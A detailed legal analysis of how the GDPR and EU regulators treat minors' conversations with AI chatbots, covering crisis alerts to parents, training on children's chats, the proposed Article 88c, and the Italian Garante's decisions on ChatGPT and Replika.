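Article 24 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires both public authorities and private companies to make the child's best interests a primary consideration. Those interests can conflict. If a boy discloses something in a chat that suggests his life is at risk, alerting his father may help keep him alive at the expense of his interest in keeping the disclosure secret.

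Confidentiality itself can offer minors some protection. In the Ipsos BVA survey, 35% of the young French people who ask AI for personal advice said they did so partly to talk about things they tell nobody. Some of them would probably write less if they expected a report to their parents, and the chatbot then couldn't direct them to help. Compulsory parental oversight also has critics outside Europe. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) opposes a US bill because it would compel such oversight.

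If a child discloses suicidal thoughts and has a plan and the means to carry it out, the provider should put protection before confidentiality, because the child can survive a breach of confidence. If the thoughts are passing and the child says they are safe tonight, the provider should start with help in the chat and let the child choose an adult to involve. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, announced in July 2026, covers any teenager who discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI and whose parents use Instagram's supervision tools. Such a broad threshold is harder to justify on the basis of vital interests.

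An alert to the father should state that his son may be at risk of hurting himself and explain what to do in the next hour. It should leave out the boy's question about his sexuality and quote nothing he wrote. This fits OpenAI's promise to share only the information needed for safety. If the chat suggests that the father might hurt the boy, the reviewer should contact the emergency services or a child protection service instead. An IP address gives only a rough location, so the reviewer may have to ask the boy where he is so that they can find him.

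The provider should also decide how long to keep the warning on his account. It may still be useful the next evening, but a year later it is a health record about a child who may have recovered. Roeingh notes that the proposed KIDS Act would limit chatbots' memory partly because sensitive information builds up. A short expiry date would prevent that build-up, and a trained reviewer could extend it if the danger continues.

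## Using minors' conversations to train models

When Fennel made its plan, it assumed it would not train models on its pupils' chats. Suppose it now wants to, because many pupils give up halfway through fractions problems and the developers think the model would explain fractions better after training on a million real conversations.

Training is a separate purpose from answering the pupil, because Fennel can answer her whether or not the company later uses her text for training. Under the strict test in the Meta judgment, training is therefore not necessary for the contract, which in practice leaves legitimate interests or consent as the legal basis.

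The company collected its existing chats when it had no plans to train models on them. Because some pupils confided private matters in those chats, it is hard to show that training is a compatible new purpose under Article 6(4). The company would do better to tell users about the training first and use only the chats they write afterwards.

### What happens to a chat in training

Developers usually start by selecting conversations and removing names, email addresses and other obvious identifiers. They then adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so that it predicts such text better or gives more of the answers reviewers preferred. The model can memorise unusual passages, especially ones that recur in the data, even though it doesn't store the chats as files. A stranger may later extract such a passage with the right prompt.

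Removing names from a conversation may not make it anonymous. If a message describes a girl at a particular school in Lyon who has skipped lunch for two weeks, many of her classmates could still identify her.

Deleting a child's conversation doesn't undo training that has already used it. *Regulating the Irreversible* (Privacy World, 2026) points out that the EDPB now acknowledges that a model can't easily be made to unlearn what it has learned. Retraining a large model from scratch without the child's text is possible in principle but extremely expensive. Adults face the same problem, but children write more that they will later want to take back.

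The pupil also gains little from the training, because she may have moved on to algebra by the time the new model is ready. The company and later pupils benefit instead. Those pupils are third parties whose interests the company may rely on under Article 6(1)(f), so its case is stronger than Meta's was on Instagram at the first step, showing a legitimate interest. Its case is weaker in the balancing test, because it has to justify using one child's words mostly to benefit others.

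### The three-step test applied to training

The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's DPC. The Dutch version (EDPB, 2025) lists the DPC's four questions: when a model counts as anonymous, how a controller can show that legitimate interests is a suitable basis for developing a model, how it can show the same for using one, and how unlawful development affects a model's later use. On the second question, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that a controller can have a legitimate interest in using data to develop an AI model, but that the EDPB attaches various conditions.

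The opinion does not analyse sensitive data, DPIAs or the compatibility test in Article 6(4). It covers models in general, not products for children, so a provider has to work out for itself how to weigh children's interests in the balancing test.

At the first step, the EDPB accepts developing a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest. Fennel's company should be more precise and write that it wants to explain fractions to 13-year-olds in fewer steps.

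Necessity is harder to show, because the company has to ask whether it could reach the same result with much less personal data or none. It could write artificial exercises containing typical mistakes, pay adult volunteers to play confused pupils, or keep only the equation and the line where the pupil went wrong. If any of these worked about as well, a million full conversations would not be necessary. Developers of a general assistant have a better argument, because they can't list in advance everything people will ask.

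The balance depends largely on what users can reasonably expect. In the EDPB's view, mentioning training in a privacy notice is not enough to show that users expect it. The provider's relationship with the user, the nature of the service and the context in which the user shared the data also matter. Many adults have heard that chatbots learn from conversations, but a 13-year-old may not know that her conversations could be used to train a model.

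Article 21 requires people exercising the right to object to give personal grounds, which is a lot to ask of a child. The opinion therefore suggests an unconditional opt-out as a safeguard, along with a reasonable interval between collecting the data and using them. The interval matters more than usual for training, because an objection that arrives after the run does not change the finished model. Fennel could wait 60 days and remind pupils halfway through that they can still opt out with a single button, without giving reasons.

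An opt-out still relies on the child to notice the setting, understand it and care about a harm that may never happen. A provider can instead train only on the chats of minors who agree, or exclude minors' chats altogether.

### Leaving minors out

Excluding minors' conversations from training is probably the most effective safeguard, but it depends on knowing which users are minors. Errors in identifying them do much less harm here than when a provider restricts accounts. If the software mistakes an adult for a teenager, an account restriction takes away a feature of the product, while she loses nothing if her chats are left out of the training data.

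A provider can therefore afford a much more suspicious cut-off for training than for access. On the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 accounts, 100,000 of them belonging to minors, the same three cut-offs would produce these training sets:

| When the system excludes an account | Accounts excluded | Minors' accounts left in | Minors as a share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 92,000 | 17,000 | 1.9% |
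| At the original cut-off | 140,000 | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| On slight suspicion | 252,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

With the most cautious setting, the provider excludes a quarter of its accounts from training and still has 748,000 left. It would be hard to argue that a large AI company needs more. The provider should tell users that it also uses age prediction to decide which accounts to train on, though few people are likely to object.

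Some children's data will remain even with age checks. If a mother asks ChatGPT how to help her bulimic daughter, an age check won't exclude her message because she is using an adult's account. The provider needs a content filter for such cases, though the filter will miss some of them.

Excluding minors' conversations from training has a drawback, because a model trained without examples of how 14-year-olds write may misread their slang, explain things at the wrong level, or miss a hint that one of them is in danger. But a company can collect those examples in a study with volunteers who know what they are giving away, so it doesn't need to take them from everyone by default.

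Nearly all of Fennel's users are minors, so excluding them would leave almost no training data. Its best option is probably to let pupils donate single conversations. After a session on fractions, the app could show the pupil the text, let her cross out anything private, and ask whether the company may use it for training. Consent given this way would be about as specific and informed as consent can be. If the pupil is below the age of digital consent, a parent would have to authorise the arrangement first. The company should also state plainly that withdrawing consent later affects only future training runs.

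### The Belgian decision on a chatbot app

Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données, has dealt directly with this kind of training. On 17 November 2026, in *L'APD ordonne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, it announced a decision on an app that lets people create personalised chatbots, without naming the company. The complainants had alleged that the company lacked a valid legal basis both for training its chatbots on users' data and for running them.

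The authority divided the conversations into ordinary and sensitive data and reached opposite conclusions about training on them. It accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis for training on ordinary conversations. Its litigation chamber considered it legitimate and necessary for the company to optimise its model to make answers more coherent and exchanges more relevant. The chamber also found that chatbot users can reasonably expect this, and that the company had several safeguards in place.

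The company needed users' explicit consent for sensitive conversations but did not have it. It had also told users too little about how it processed both sensitive and ordinary data to run the chatbots and to train models. During the proceedings, it corrected its privacy policy for the ordinary data.

The company received a reprimand and an order, not a fine. It has four months to bring its training on sensitive conversations into line with the GDPR and to inform users properly about it. After that, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two breaches it has not corrected. The parties had 30 days to appeal, so the decision may not be final.

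The announcement does not mention minors, and the authority's finding on expectations concerned chatbot users in general, so a provider should be careful about applying the lenient half of the decision to minors. The CJEU's doubts about product improvement in the Meta case were strongest where the user is a child, and they carry more weight than a national decision. A 13-year-old in Brussels would have good arguments for a different result, even on ordinary chats.

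The stricter part of the rules applies to a minor at least as much as to an adult. If the age of digital consent also governs explicit consent, a minor in Belgium who has reached that age could give explicit consent without a parent's authorisation.

Separating ordinary conversations from sensitive ones before training is sensible, but a company must run software over all of them to do so, and that is itself processing of sensitive data. If the software can't tell them apart reliably, the CJEU's rule on mixed datasets could bring the whole collection under Article 9. The sensitive share may be large for a personalised chatbot, because people use it partly to talk about themselves, whereas a maths tutoring chatbot can discard every message without a number and lose little useful data.

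### A Cologne court on Snapchat's chatbot

The Regional Court of Cologne had taken a similar view of sensitive data two months earlier, in its ruling of 17 September 2026 on My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. As Föhlisch explains in *LG Köln*, the court held that a provider may not process sensitive data in a chatbot without explicit consent, even if users volunteer it. That court would therefore have rejected the argument that Fennel never asked about a pupil's eating disorder.

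The federation of German consumer organisations had brought the case. *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the notice that users had to confirm with "Okay" before their first chat. It said that My AI could use what they shared to improve the products of Snap, Snapchat's parent company, and to personalise their experience, including ads. Snapchat is open to users from 13, and a 13-year-old who has to tap "Okay" to proceed has not made anything close to an express statement about her health data.

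The federation also challenged pre-ticked boxes in the advertising settings and preselected ad topics in minors' accounts. The court confirmed that a pre-ticked box is not consent. Providers sometimes also turn the training switch on by default. Such a switch can serve as an opt-out when the provider relies on legitimate interests, but it can't prove that anyone agreed to training on sensitive messages.

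### Private messages and the DPC's statement

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user in other apps, can access much more data than the user types into a chat. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) after several weeks of talks with global technology companies it supervises. Several of these companies had planned to train their models on data that agents extract from email and direct messages, but have now committed not to.

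The DPC considers training on private communications a "serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" that does not comply with the GDPR. It is also concerned about the other people in a conversation, who are unlikely to know that an agent is reading it. The DPC told the companies that they may not train on special category data unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and it obtained commitments from several not to use such data. Talks on this point continue.

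The DPC does not discuss children separately, but they are an obvious example of the people it has in mind. A 15-year-old with no account at any AI company may message an aunt whose AI agent reads her inbox. He has seen no notice and had no chance to opt out, and an age check would not detect him because the account is his aunt's.

The statement does not settle whether a provider may train on what a teenager types to a chatbot. The DPC described private communications as email and direct messaging services. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of training, which would make little sense if all training on users' data were unlawful. Chats can still contain private messages, such as when a girl pastes a friend's texts into ChatGPT and asks what he meant. The friend is then in the same position as the nephew, and a cautious provider would filter out such passages.

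So far this is a regulator's position backed by companies' voluntary commitments. The DPC has said it will take further action where necessary, but it did not name the companies or publish the commitments, so parents can't check whether the commitments cover a particular app.

### Children's data from the public web

Much of what a model learns about children comes from web pages rather than chats: photos posted by parents, sports clubs' results for under-14 races, and teenagers' requests for advice on open forums. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover companies that scrape such pages for training or reuse a dataset someone else scraped. They expressly exclude data that an organisation already holds itself, so they don't cover a provider's own chat histories, though the GDPR still applies to those.

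The guidelines use the same three conditions for legitimate interests. According to the law firm Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, the balancing test considers whether the person is a minor and whether they could expect their words to be used to train a model. For example, a 13-year-old who asks a forum about her first period expects other girls to answer her, but she doesn't expect her question to train a model.

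Several safeguards that the EDPB suggests would protect children if companies applied them with children in mind. A company can exclude websites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data, which could include school sites and teenage advice forums. It can also filter the remaining data, replace real data with synthetic data where feasible, and delete or anonymise personal data early.

The EDPB thinks the more lenient approach from *GC and Others*, the search engine case, may be relevant to sensitive data that a scraper picks up incidentally, provided the company takes measures to prevent both collecting and spreading such data. This would be a poor argument for a companion app's own chats, because the company invites users to confide in the app, so the sensitive data they share is hardly incidental.

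These guidelines are not final. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on what adult users in the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia had brought the case in urgent proceedings. After a preliminary examination, the court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. It took into account that Meta used only public posts, removed some identifying details, and let users object or make their posts private beforehand.

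Meta had excluded public content from the accounts of EU users under 18, so the ruling gives no direct support to a company that wants to train on such content. It also doesn't support training on private chats, because the reasoning relied largely on the posts being public. The ruling does show that excluding minors' accounts can still leave children's data in the training set. If a father publicly posts a photo of his daughter's birthday, it counts as an adult's post, and the girl can't use his account to object.

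### When the training was unlawful

Suppose Fennel's company trains a model on its pupils' chats without a valid legal basis, and a regulator finds out a year later. EDPB Opinion 28/2024 distinguishes three situations involving models developed with unlawfully processed personal data.

- Fennel's company runs the model itself, and the model still contains personal data. Authorities then have to assess case by case whether training and running the model are separate purposes, and how far the missing basis for the first affects the second.
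- Another company, say a maker of school software, licenses the model and runs it. That company must make an appropriate check of its own, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. It can't just rely on Fennel's assurances.
- Fennel's company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. If the company can prove this, the GDPR does not apply to running the model as such, and the unlawful training does not make its use unlawful. The GDPR still applies to new prompts.

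A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them through ordinary questions, is insignificant, taking into account all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A model doesn't meet this standard merely because its weights are numbers.

The last situation gives companies an incentive to train first and anonymise later, keeping a product they could not have built lawfully. Authorities can still penalise the training itself. They can impose a fine, temporarily restrict processing, or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or even the model. A regulator would have to consider whether deletion is proportionate for a general model that cost hundreds of millions to train, but it is a realistic outcome for a small model like Fennel's.

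With little effort, the company can keep a copy of the model from before it was trained on the pupils' chats and record which conversations went into each training run. It can then return to the earlier version in an afternoon. Without those records, it may have no way to show a regulator which children's data the model contains.

The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis, which shows that questions about the legal basis for training can arise long after a model is released.

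### What providers do with teenagers' chats

OpenAI's policy has no separate rule on using teenagers' conversations for training. Parents can turn training off through the parental controls, but this helps only teenagers whose parents have linked an account and found the setting. Giving feedback can also make a chat available for training, and a 14-year-old who taps the thumbs-down because a reply upset her is unlikely to be thinking about training.

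Training is more intrusive when people read the chats. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reported in September that OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats, and that under a 2025 CJEU ruling the company collecting the data must inform users. A privacy notice for children should mention human readers near the top. A child will find "People who work for us may read some of your chats" easier to understand than an explanation of model weights, and it is more likely to affect what she types.

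Other companies have drawn the line at various ages:

| Provider | What it announced or stated | What this means for a minor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on legitimate interests, with an opt-out | She or a parent with a linked account has to switch it off |
| Google, for under-13s (2025) | No training on chats from accounts that parents manage through Family Link | The company excludes her |
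| Google, for teenagers (2025) | The activity setting that allows such use is off by default under 18 | She has to switch it on |
| Meta, for EU accounts (2025) | No training on public content from accounts of under-18s | The company excludes her posts; her questions to Meta AI are a separate matter |
| Anthropic (2025) | Claude is for adults only; users choose whether to allow training | The company excludes her if it finds out her age, and otherwise treats her as an adult |

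Google's approach to teenagers in 2025 makes it harder for a competitor to claim that it must train on minors' chats by default. A regulator applying the necessity test would want to know why the competitor needs to do so when another large provider does not. Providers' policies change often, so parents should check the current settings.

### The proposed Article 88c

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, allowing companies to rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for developing and operating AI, where appropriate, unless another EU or national law explicitly requires consent.

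The Commission's text mentions children only once, and that mention repeats the wording of Article 6(1)(f), so it adds no protection for them. The proposal's unconditional right to object could matter more to minors, because they would not have to give reasons. So could the exception for laws that require consent, since Italy could argue that its rule on parental consent for under-14s is such a law.

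The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, justifies the change on the grounds that AI development needs data, including personal data, and supports growth and innovation. It says that when weighing the interests involved, companies should consider whether the training benefits the person and society, for example by removing bias or making answers safe and accurate. The draft leaves all other conditions of Article 6(1)(f) in place. Legal certainty is another argument for the change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that providers often rely on legitimate interests for training already, though lawyers dispute whether they may.

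The same draft would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in a dataset although the company doesn't need them. The company would have to take effective measures to avoid collecting such data and remove what it finds. If removal would mean re-engineering the model, the company could instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching others. A girl's account of her eating disorder might lawfully stay in a model as long as nobody could extract it. The exception would not cover a company that needs the sensitive data, for instance to train a model to recognise eating disorders.

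National governments changed course twice. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on a compromise of 15 April 2026 in which the governments opposed Article 88c. By September the idea had returned as Article 88bis in a leaked text from the Irish presidency. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany had wanted, among other things, the effects to be assessed beforehand.

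Critics disagree with the Council about what the new article would do. noyb's *AI*, a statement by the privacy group that Max Schrems founded, argues that it would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful and put companies' profits above users' rights. It also says the Council only refers to existing duties, such as the ordinary right to object in Article 21. Rudl describes a less drastic change, in which Article 6 remains the legal basis and the right to object still applies. If the full balancing test survives, noyb's reading goes too far, but a court may well give the company's interests more weight once lawmakers have endorsed AI training in general. If noyb is right about the safeguards, children would lose the unconditional opt-out that the Commission had offered.

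White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data. This is stricter than the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition for pseudonymised data, which could have taken chats without names outside the GDPR for some companies.

In February 2026, Eurochild's *Children's Rights in the Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from more than 80 organisations and experts, asked Parliament to explicitly exclude children's data from use in training AI systems. The letter concerned the separate part of the package on the AI Act, which has since become law, but it cited Article 88c as part of the problem. It also overstates the protection of Article 8, because that article does not apply where a company relies on legitimate interests, as Article 88c would encourage companies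 to do.

Teachers' unions raised a related objection in September. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) urged governments to reject the leaked text because it would let large technology companies use students' and educators' data for training.

Lawmakers could easily draft an exclusion that bars companies from training on data they know, or have good reason to believe, come from a minor, unless the minor or a parent has consented. Providers that already exclude minors' data from training would have to change little. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council will begin only then.

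## The Italian decisions on ChatGPT and Replika

In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied the GDPR to block the companion app Replika and then ChatGPT in Italy, partly because neither service checked whether its users were children. It later fined OpenAI €15 million and Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. The Court of Rome annulled OpenAI's fine in March 2026 without examining what the company had done, and Luka is challenging its fine.

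### The emergency order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It could also reveal subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Up to 440 of those subscribers were in Italy. The Garante opened an investigation into the leak and soon widened it. On 30 March its president temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

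Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), or Decision 755, describes four concerns the Garante had besides the leak. OpenAI told people too little about what it did with their data, and it had no legal basis for training its models. ChatGPT made false statements about people. And although OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, nothing stopped younger children from signing up.

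After a video meeting with OpenAI's managers, the Garante set nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the ban as soon as OpenAI met the first seven. Grouped by subject, the nine were:

- Information: publish a notice explaining the training to users and non-users, and show users the link before they register.
- Rights: give people tools to object to training and to have false statements about them corrected or erased.
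- Legal basis: stop relying on contract for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interests instead.
- Age: ask everyone in Italy for their age at their first visit and turn minors away. By 31 May, submit a plan for real age verification that would keep out children under 13, and older minors without a parent's express agreement.
- Publicity: by 15 May, run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante.

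The Garante imposed its condition on legal basis three months before the CJEU set its strict test for contracts in the Meta case. Both restrict reliance on contract as a legal basis. The Garante let OpenAI choose between the two remaining bases, and OpenAI chose legitimate interests.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. Its new age gate asked for a date of birth, refused anyone under 13, and required users aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed. This was looser than the Garante's wording, which called for turning away all minors based on their stated age. The Garante still counted the gate in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine.

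OpenAI hired the verification company Yoti in autumn 2023 to carry out the stronger checks, for users in Italy only. By November, these users could take a selfie from which Yoti estimated their age, scan an identity document, or authorise a very small payment with a card in their own name. Yoti told OpenAI only the result. None of the three methods shows that a 15-year-old's parent has agreed, although the Garante had asked for that too. The Garante did not return to this point in Decision 755, which covers the situation up to 30 March 2023.

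### The finding on legal basis

In Decision 755, the Garante found that OpenAI had breached Articles 5(2) and 6 in its training, and this finding covered everyone whose data OpenAI had used. The lack of age checks was a separate breach under Articles 24 and 25(1). The Garante did not find that OpenAI processed children's data without a legal basis, although the decision is often summarized that way.

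OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before the processing started. It launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By its own account, it began work on a legitimate interests assessment with outside lawyers on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The copy it eventually gave the Garante was undated.

OpenAI replied that it had not needed such a document at launch. It had released ChatGPT as a free research preview with an English interface, had not expected so many users and had not targeted Italy. In its view, the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU discovered the tool and used it as a service.

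The Garante answered that an offer depends on what the provider intends, not on what users discover. It inferred that OpenAI intended to serve the whole world because the website was free, easy to use and open to people in the EU. This inference isn't entirely convincing, because under Recital 23 being accessible in the EU is not enough to show that intention. The Garante also pointed out that OpenAI had started its GDPR paperwork within six weeks. This suggests that by January OpenAI expected the GDPR to apply, but it is weaker evidence about November.

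The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests can justify training at all. It regarded this as a continuing matter, for which Ireland's DPC had since become responsible, and sent the file to the DPC. It did the same with ChatGPT's false statements about people.

The Garante also found that OpenAI had informed people badly, in breach of Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13. In March 2023 the privacy policy existed only in English, even for minors, and new users could not read it before entering their data. OpenAI had described training on chats as a way to "improve" its services. Few adults would guess from this that their conversations might train a language model, and a 13-year-old would be even less likely to. OpenAI pointed to a pop-up about human reviewers and to some 170 research papers and posts. The Garante saw no reason to expect that ordinary people had come across the research,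 especially those who had never used ChatGPT.

### The finding on age checks

In March 2023, OpenAI's terms allowed users aged 13 and over but required a parent's permission for anyone under 18. OpenAI told the Garante that this permission was meant to support the validity of its contract with the teenager and was not consent under the GDPR.

The Garante accepted OpenAI's explanation but held that, if the contract required a parent's permission, OpenAI had to find out which users were minors and have them confirm that they had that permission. OpenAI did not ask users their age, so it could not show that its contracts with minors were valid under national law. It also had no way to keep out children under 13, whom its own terms excluded.

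OpenAI objected that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification. It had also built safeguards for users of every age, such as filters against sexual and violent answers. The Garante replied that the lack of a common European standard for age checks did not release OpenAI from its duties. The two positions are partly compatible, because a company whose contracts depend on age needs some way of learning it, even if no general duty to verify age exists.

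The Garante dropped its charge under Article 8 because that article applies only when consent is the legal basis, and OpenAI relied on contract to provide ChatGPT. Danish critics complained about the same gap in the case of Snapchat and TikTok. OpenAI still needed a parent's agreement, however, because relying on contract also required one, and the Garante enforced that requirement through Articles 24 and 25.

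The Garante did not hold that OpenAI had no legal basis for answering a 14-year-old's prompts, which would have followed if the contracts were invalid and no other basis applied. It never examined whether OpenAI could have relied on legitimate interests, which Meta had used as a fallback on Instagram for children who cannot make a contract. The EDPB rejected that basis for publishing those children's contact details, but answering a prompt is far less intrusive.

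The Garante also did not define what would have been enough. In April 2023 it had accepted a question about age as a first step, so a date-of-birth box with a line about parents might have spared OpenAI the most serious part of this finding if it had been there at launch. Adding one would have cost very little for a service with 1.8 million monthly users in Italy.

### How the €15 million was made up

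| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Legal basis for training, information and age checks, taken together | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to report the leak to the Garante | €320,000 |

The Garante treated the first three breaches as one connected course of conduct and considered the lack of information the most serious, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fine was for the missing age checks. The Garante did take children into account when judging how serious the breaches were. It thought the training data had probably included information about minors, because OpenAI neither checked ages nor filtered out minors' data.

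More than a third of the total fine was for OpenAI's failure to agree a media campaign with the Garante beforehand, not for ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its technology chief, bought space in two newspapers and prepared a video. It called the failure a misunderstanding and offered to run a new campaign. In addition to the fine, the Garante ordered a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

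The smallest part of the fine concerned the leak. OpenAI reported it to the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, within the 72 hours the GDPR allows, and expected that authority to pass the information on. But OpenAI founded its Irish company only the next day, and until it had an establishment in the EU, it had to notify the authority of each country where the leak affected people.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

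OpenAI challenged Decision 755 in court on ten grounds. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, because the Garante was no longer competent to make it.

The dispute depended on the order of events. The Garante sent OpenAI its formal allegations on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its establishment in the EU, which made the DPC the lead authority. The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November.

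The GDPR does not specify what happens to a pending case when a company gains an EU establishment. In Opinion 8/2019, the EDPB concluded that the case passes to the new lead authority and that competence becomes fixed only when an authority adopts its final decision.

The Garante argued that this rule covers only ongoing breaches. In its view, a company that launches a service without a legal basis completes the breach on the day of the launch, and the authority responsible at that time may punish it later. The Garante had therefore kept the breaches it considered complete and sent the continuing ones to Ireland.

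The court rejected this argument. The EDPB had written that its opinion "mainly" concerned continuing breaches, which the court took to mean that the opinion could also cover completed ones. The court also objected that a judge would have to examine the breach to determine which authority was competent, although competence should be settled first, and that a single case could be divided between two countries, as this one had been. Other authorities with open cases against OpenAI had transferred their files to the Irish authority.

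The court has the better argument on certainty, since lawyers can disagree for years about whether a missing legal basis is a single event or a continuing state. The drawback of its rule is that a company under investigation can move the case to another country by opening a genuine establishment there before the decision. OpenAI gained its lead authority 20 days after receiving the allegations, but it had founded the Irish company ten months before receiving them, so it is unlikely to have done so to escape the case.

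The judgment does not undo the emergency order of March 2023. OpenAI had no EU establishment then, and the court accepted that the Garante was also entitled to open the later proceedings. An authority that is not the lead supervisory authority can still take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection.

### What the court left undecided

The court did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds, which raised these questions:

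- whether the breaches were in fact continuing ones, so that the case belonged to Ireland even on the Garante's own theory
- whether the GDPR applied to ChatGPT from the day of its launch
- whether OpenAI should have reported the leak to the Garante
- whether it had failed to identify a legal basis for training
- whether its privacy information was inadequate
- whether the lack of age checks broke Articles 24 and 25
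- whether it had disobeyed the order about the information campaign
- whether the fine was lawful and fair
- whether the compulsory six-month campaign was justified

No valid decision therefore establishes whether OpenAI's conduct was lawful. *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), a June analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, describes the alleged breaches as "intact". The allegations do remain, but the Garante's findings were annulled along with its decision. Some facts do not depend on that decision because they come from OpenAI itself. It gave the date of its first draft assessment, and it defended the lack of age verification as lawful without claiming to have had any.

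The Garante has not explicitly abandoned Decision 755, and its website describes the removal of the text as temporary. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the regulator could not say whether it would appeal the day after the judgment, when the court's reasons were not yet available. ADVANT Nctm mentioned no appeal in June. Italian law allows only an appeal on points of law to the Court of Cassation, normally within six months of publication, plus the August recess. That period ended in October 2026, so the annulment is final unless the Garante appealed in time.

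The firm presumed that the DPC would now deal with the alleged breaches, but it reported no Irish steps to do so. The Garante sent the DPC part of the file in 2024, including the question of legitimate interests as a legal basis for training. Under Opinion 8/2019, the DPC may use the evidence that the Garante collected. It is unclear whether the DPC will pursue the missing age gate of a 2022 product, because OpenAI has since replaced its age checks more than once.

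### Replika

Replika lets users create a virtual companion and choose whether it acts as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Its developer, Luka, says the app is for adults. According to JD Supra, the Garante stepped in because of press reports about risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. On 2 February 2023, it barred Luka from processing the data of users in Italy, and Luka blocked access from the country.

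In June 2023 the Garante offered to suspend the ban if Luka met six conditions. These included an age gate on every registration page, a pause to stop rejected children from trying another birth date, and a plan for keeping minors out, possibly by analysing what users write. Luka reported in July that it had met the conditions. The Garante brought formal charges in February 2024, and Luka neither answered them nor asked for a hearing.

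Luka had earlier claimed an establishment in the Netherlands, stating that some of its decision-makers worked there. This would have made the Dutch authority the lead authority. The final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), records that Luka did not name the Dutch company. Luka's privacy policy and terms did not mention a Dutch company either, so the Garante kept the case.

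#### No legal basis for any particular operation

In February 2023, Replika's privacy policy had one short passage on legal bases, which said that Luka processed data where necessary for the service, where the user had consented, or where the law otherwise authorised it. The policy did not connect any of these bases to a specific use of the data, so a user could not tell whether Luka relied on contract or consent to store her conversations. It also did not mention a legal basis for training.

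The Garante objected that the law recognises a legal obligation as a basis, not a mere authorisation. This reading is somewhat ungenerous, because Luka may have meant the remaining bases in Article 6, including legitimate interests. But the finding doesn't depend on which reading is correct, because users can't tell from a phrase covering all the remaining bases which one Luka relied on.

Luka later explained that it relied on contract for the conversations and on legitimate interests for developing its model. Its DPIA mentioned both bases but was undated and unsigned, and it omitted the three steps that legitimate interests require. The Garante found a breach of Articles 5(1)(a) and 6. As with ChatGPT, it did not decide whether the chosen bases were valid.

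#### Minors excluded on paper

To register for Replika in February 2023, users gave their name, email address and gender. The Garante found no age check at registration or later, and the app did not block users who said they were under 18. These users could receive sexually explicit answers. Luka maintained that its mobile app already had an age gate at the time, that Apple's store rated it 17+ and that adult content was behind a paywall.

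In Replika's privacy policy, Luka asked only children under 13 not to submit data, a request it had included because of an American law. A 15-year-old who read the policy could reasonably conclude that she was allowed to use the service.

The Garante based this part of the decision on data minimisation and on Articles 24 and 25(1). A service for adults does not need children's data, so all the data Luka collected from minors exceeded what its purpose required. This argument does not depend on a general duty to verify age, so it is useful against any provider that writes "18+" in its terms but does nothing to enforce the limit.

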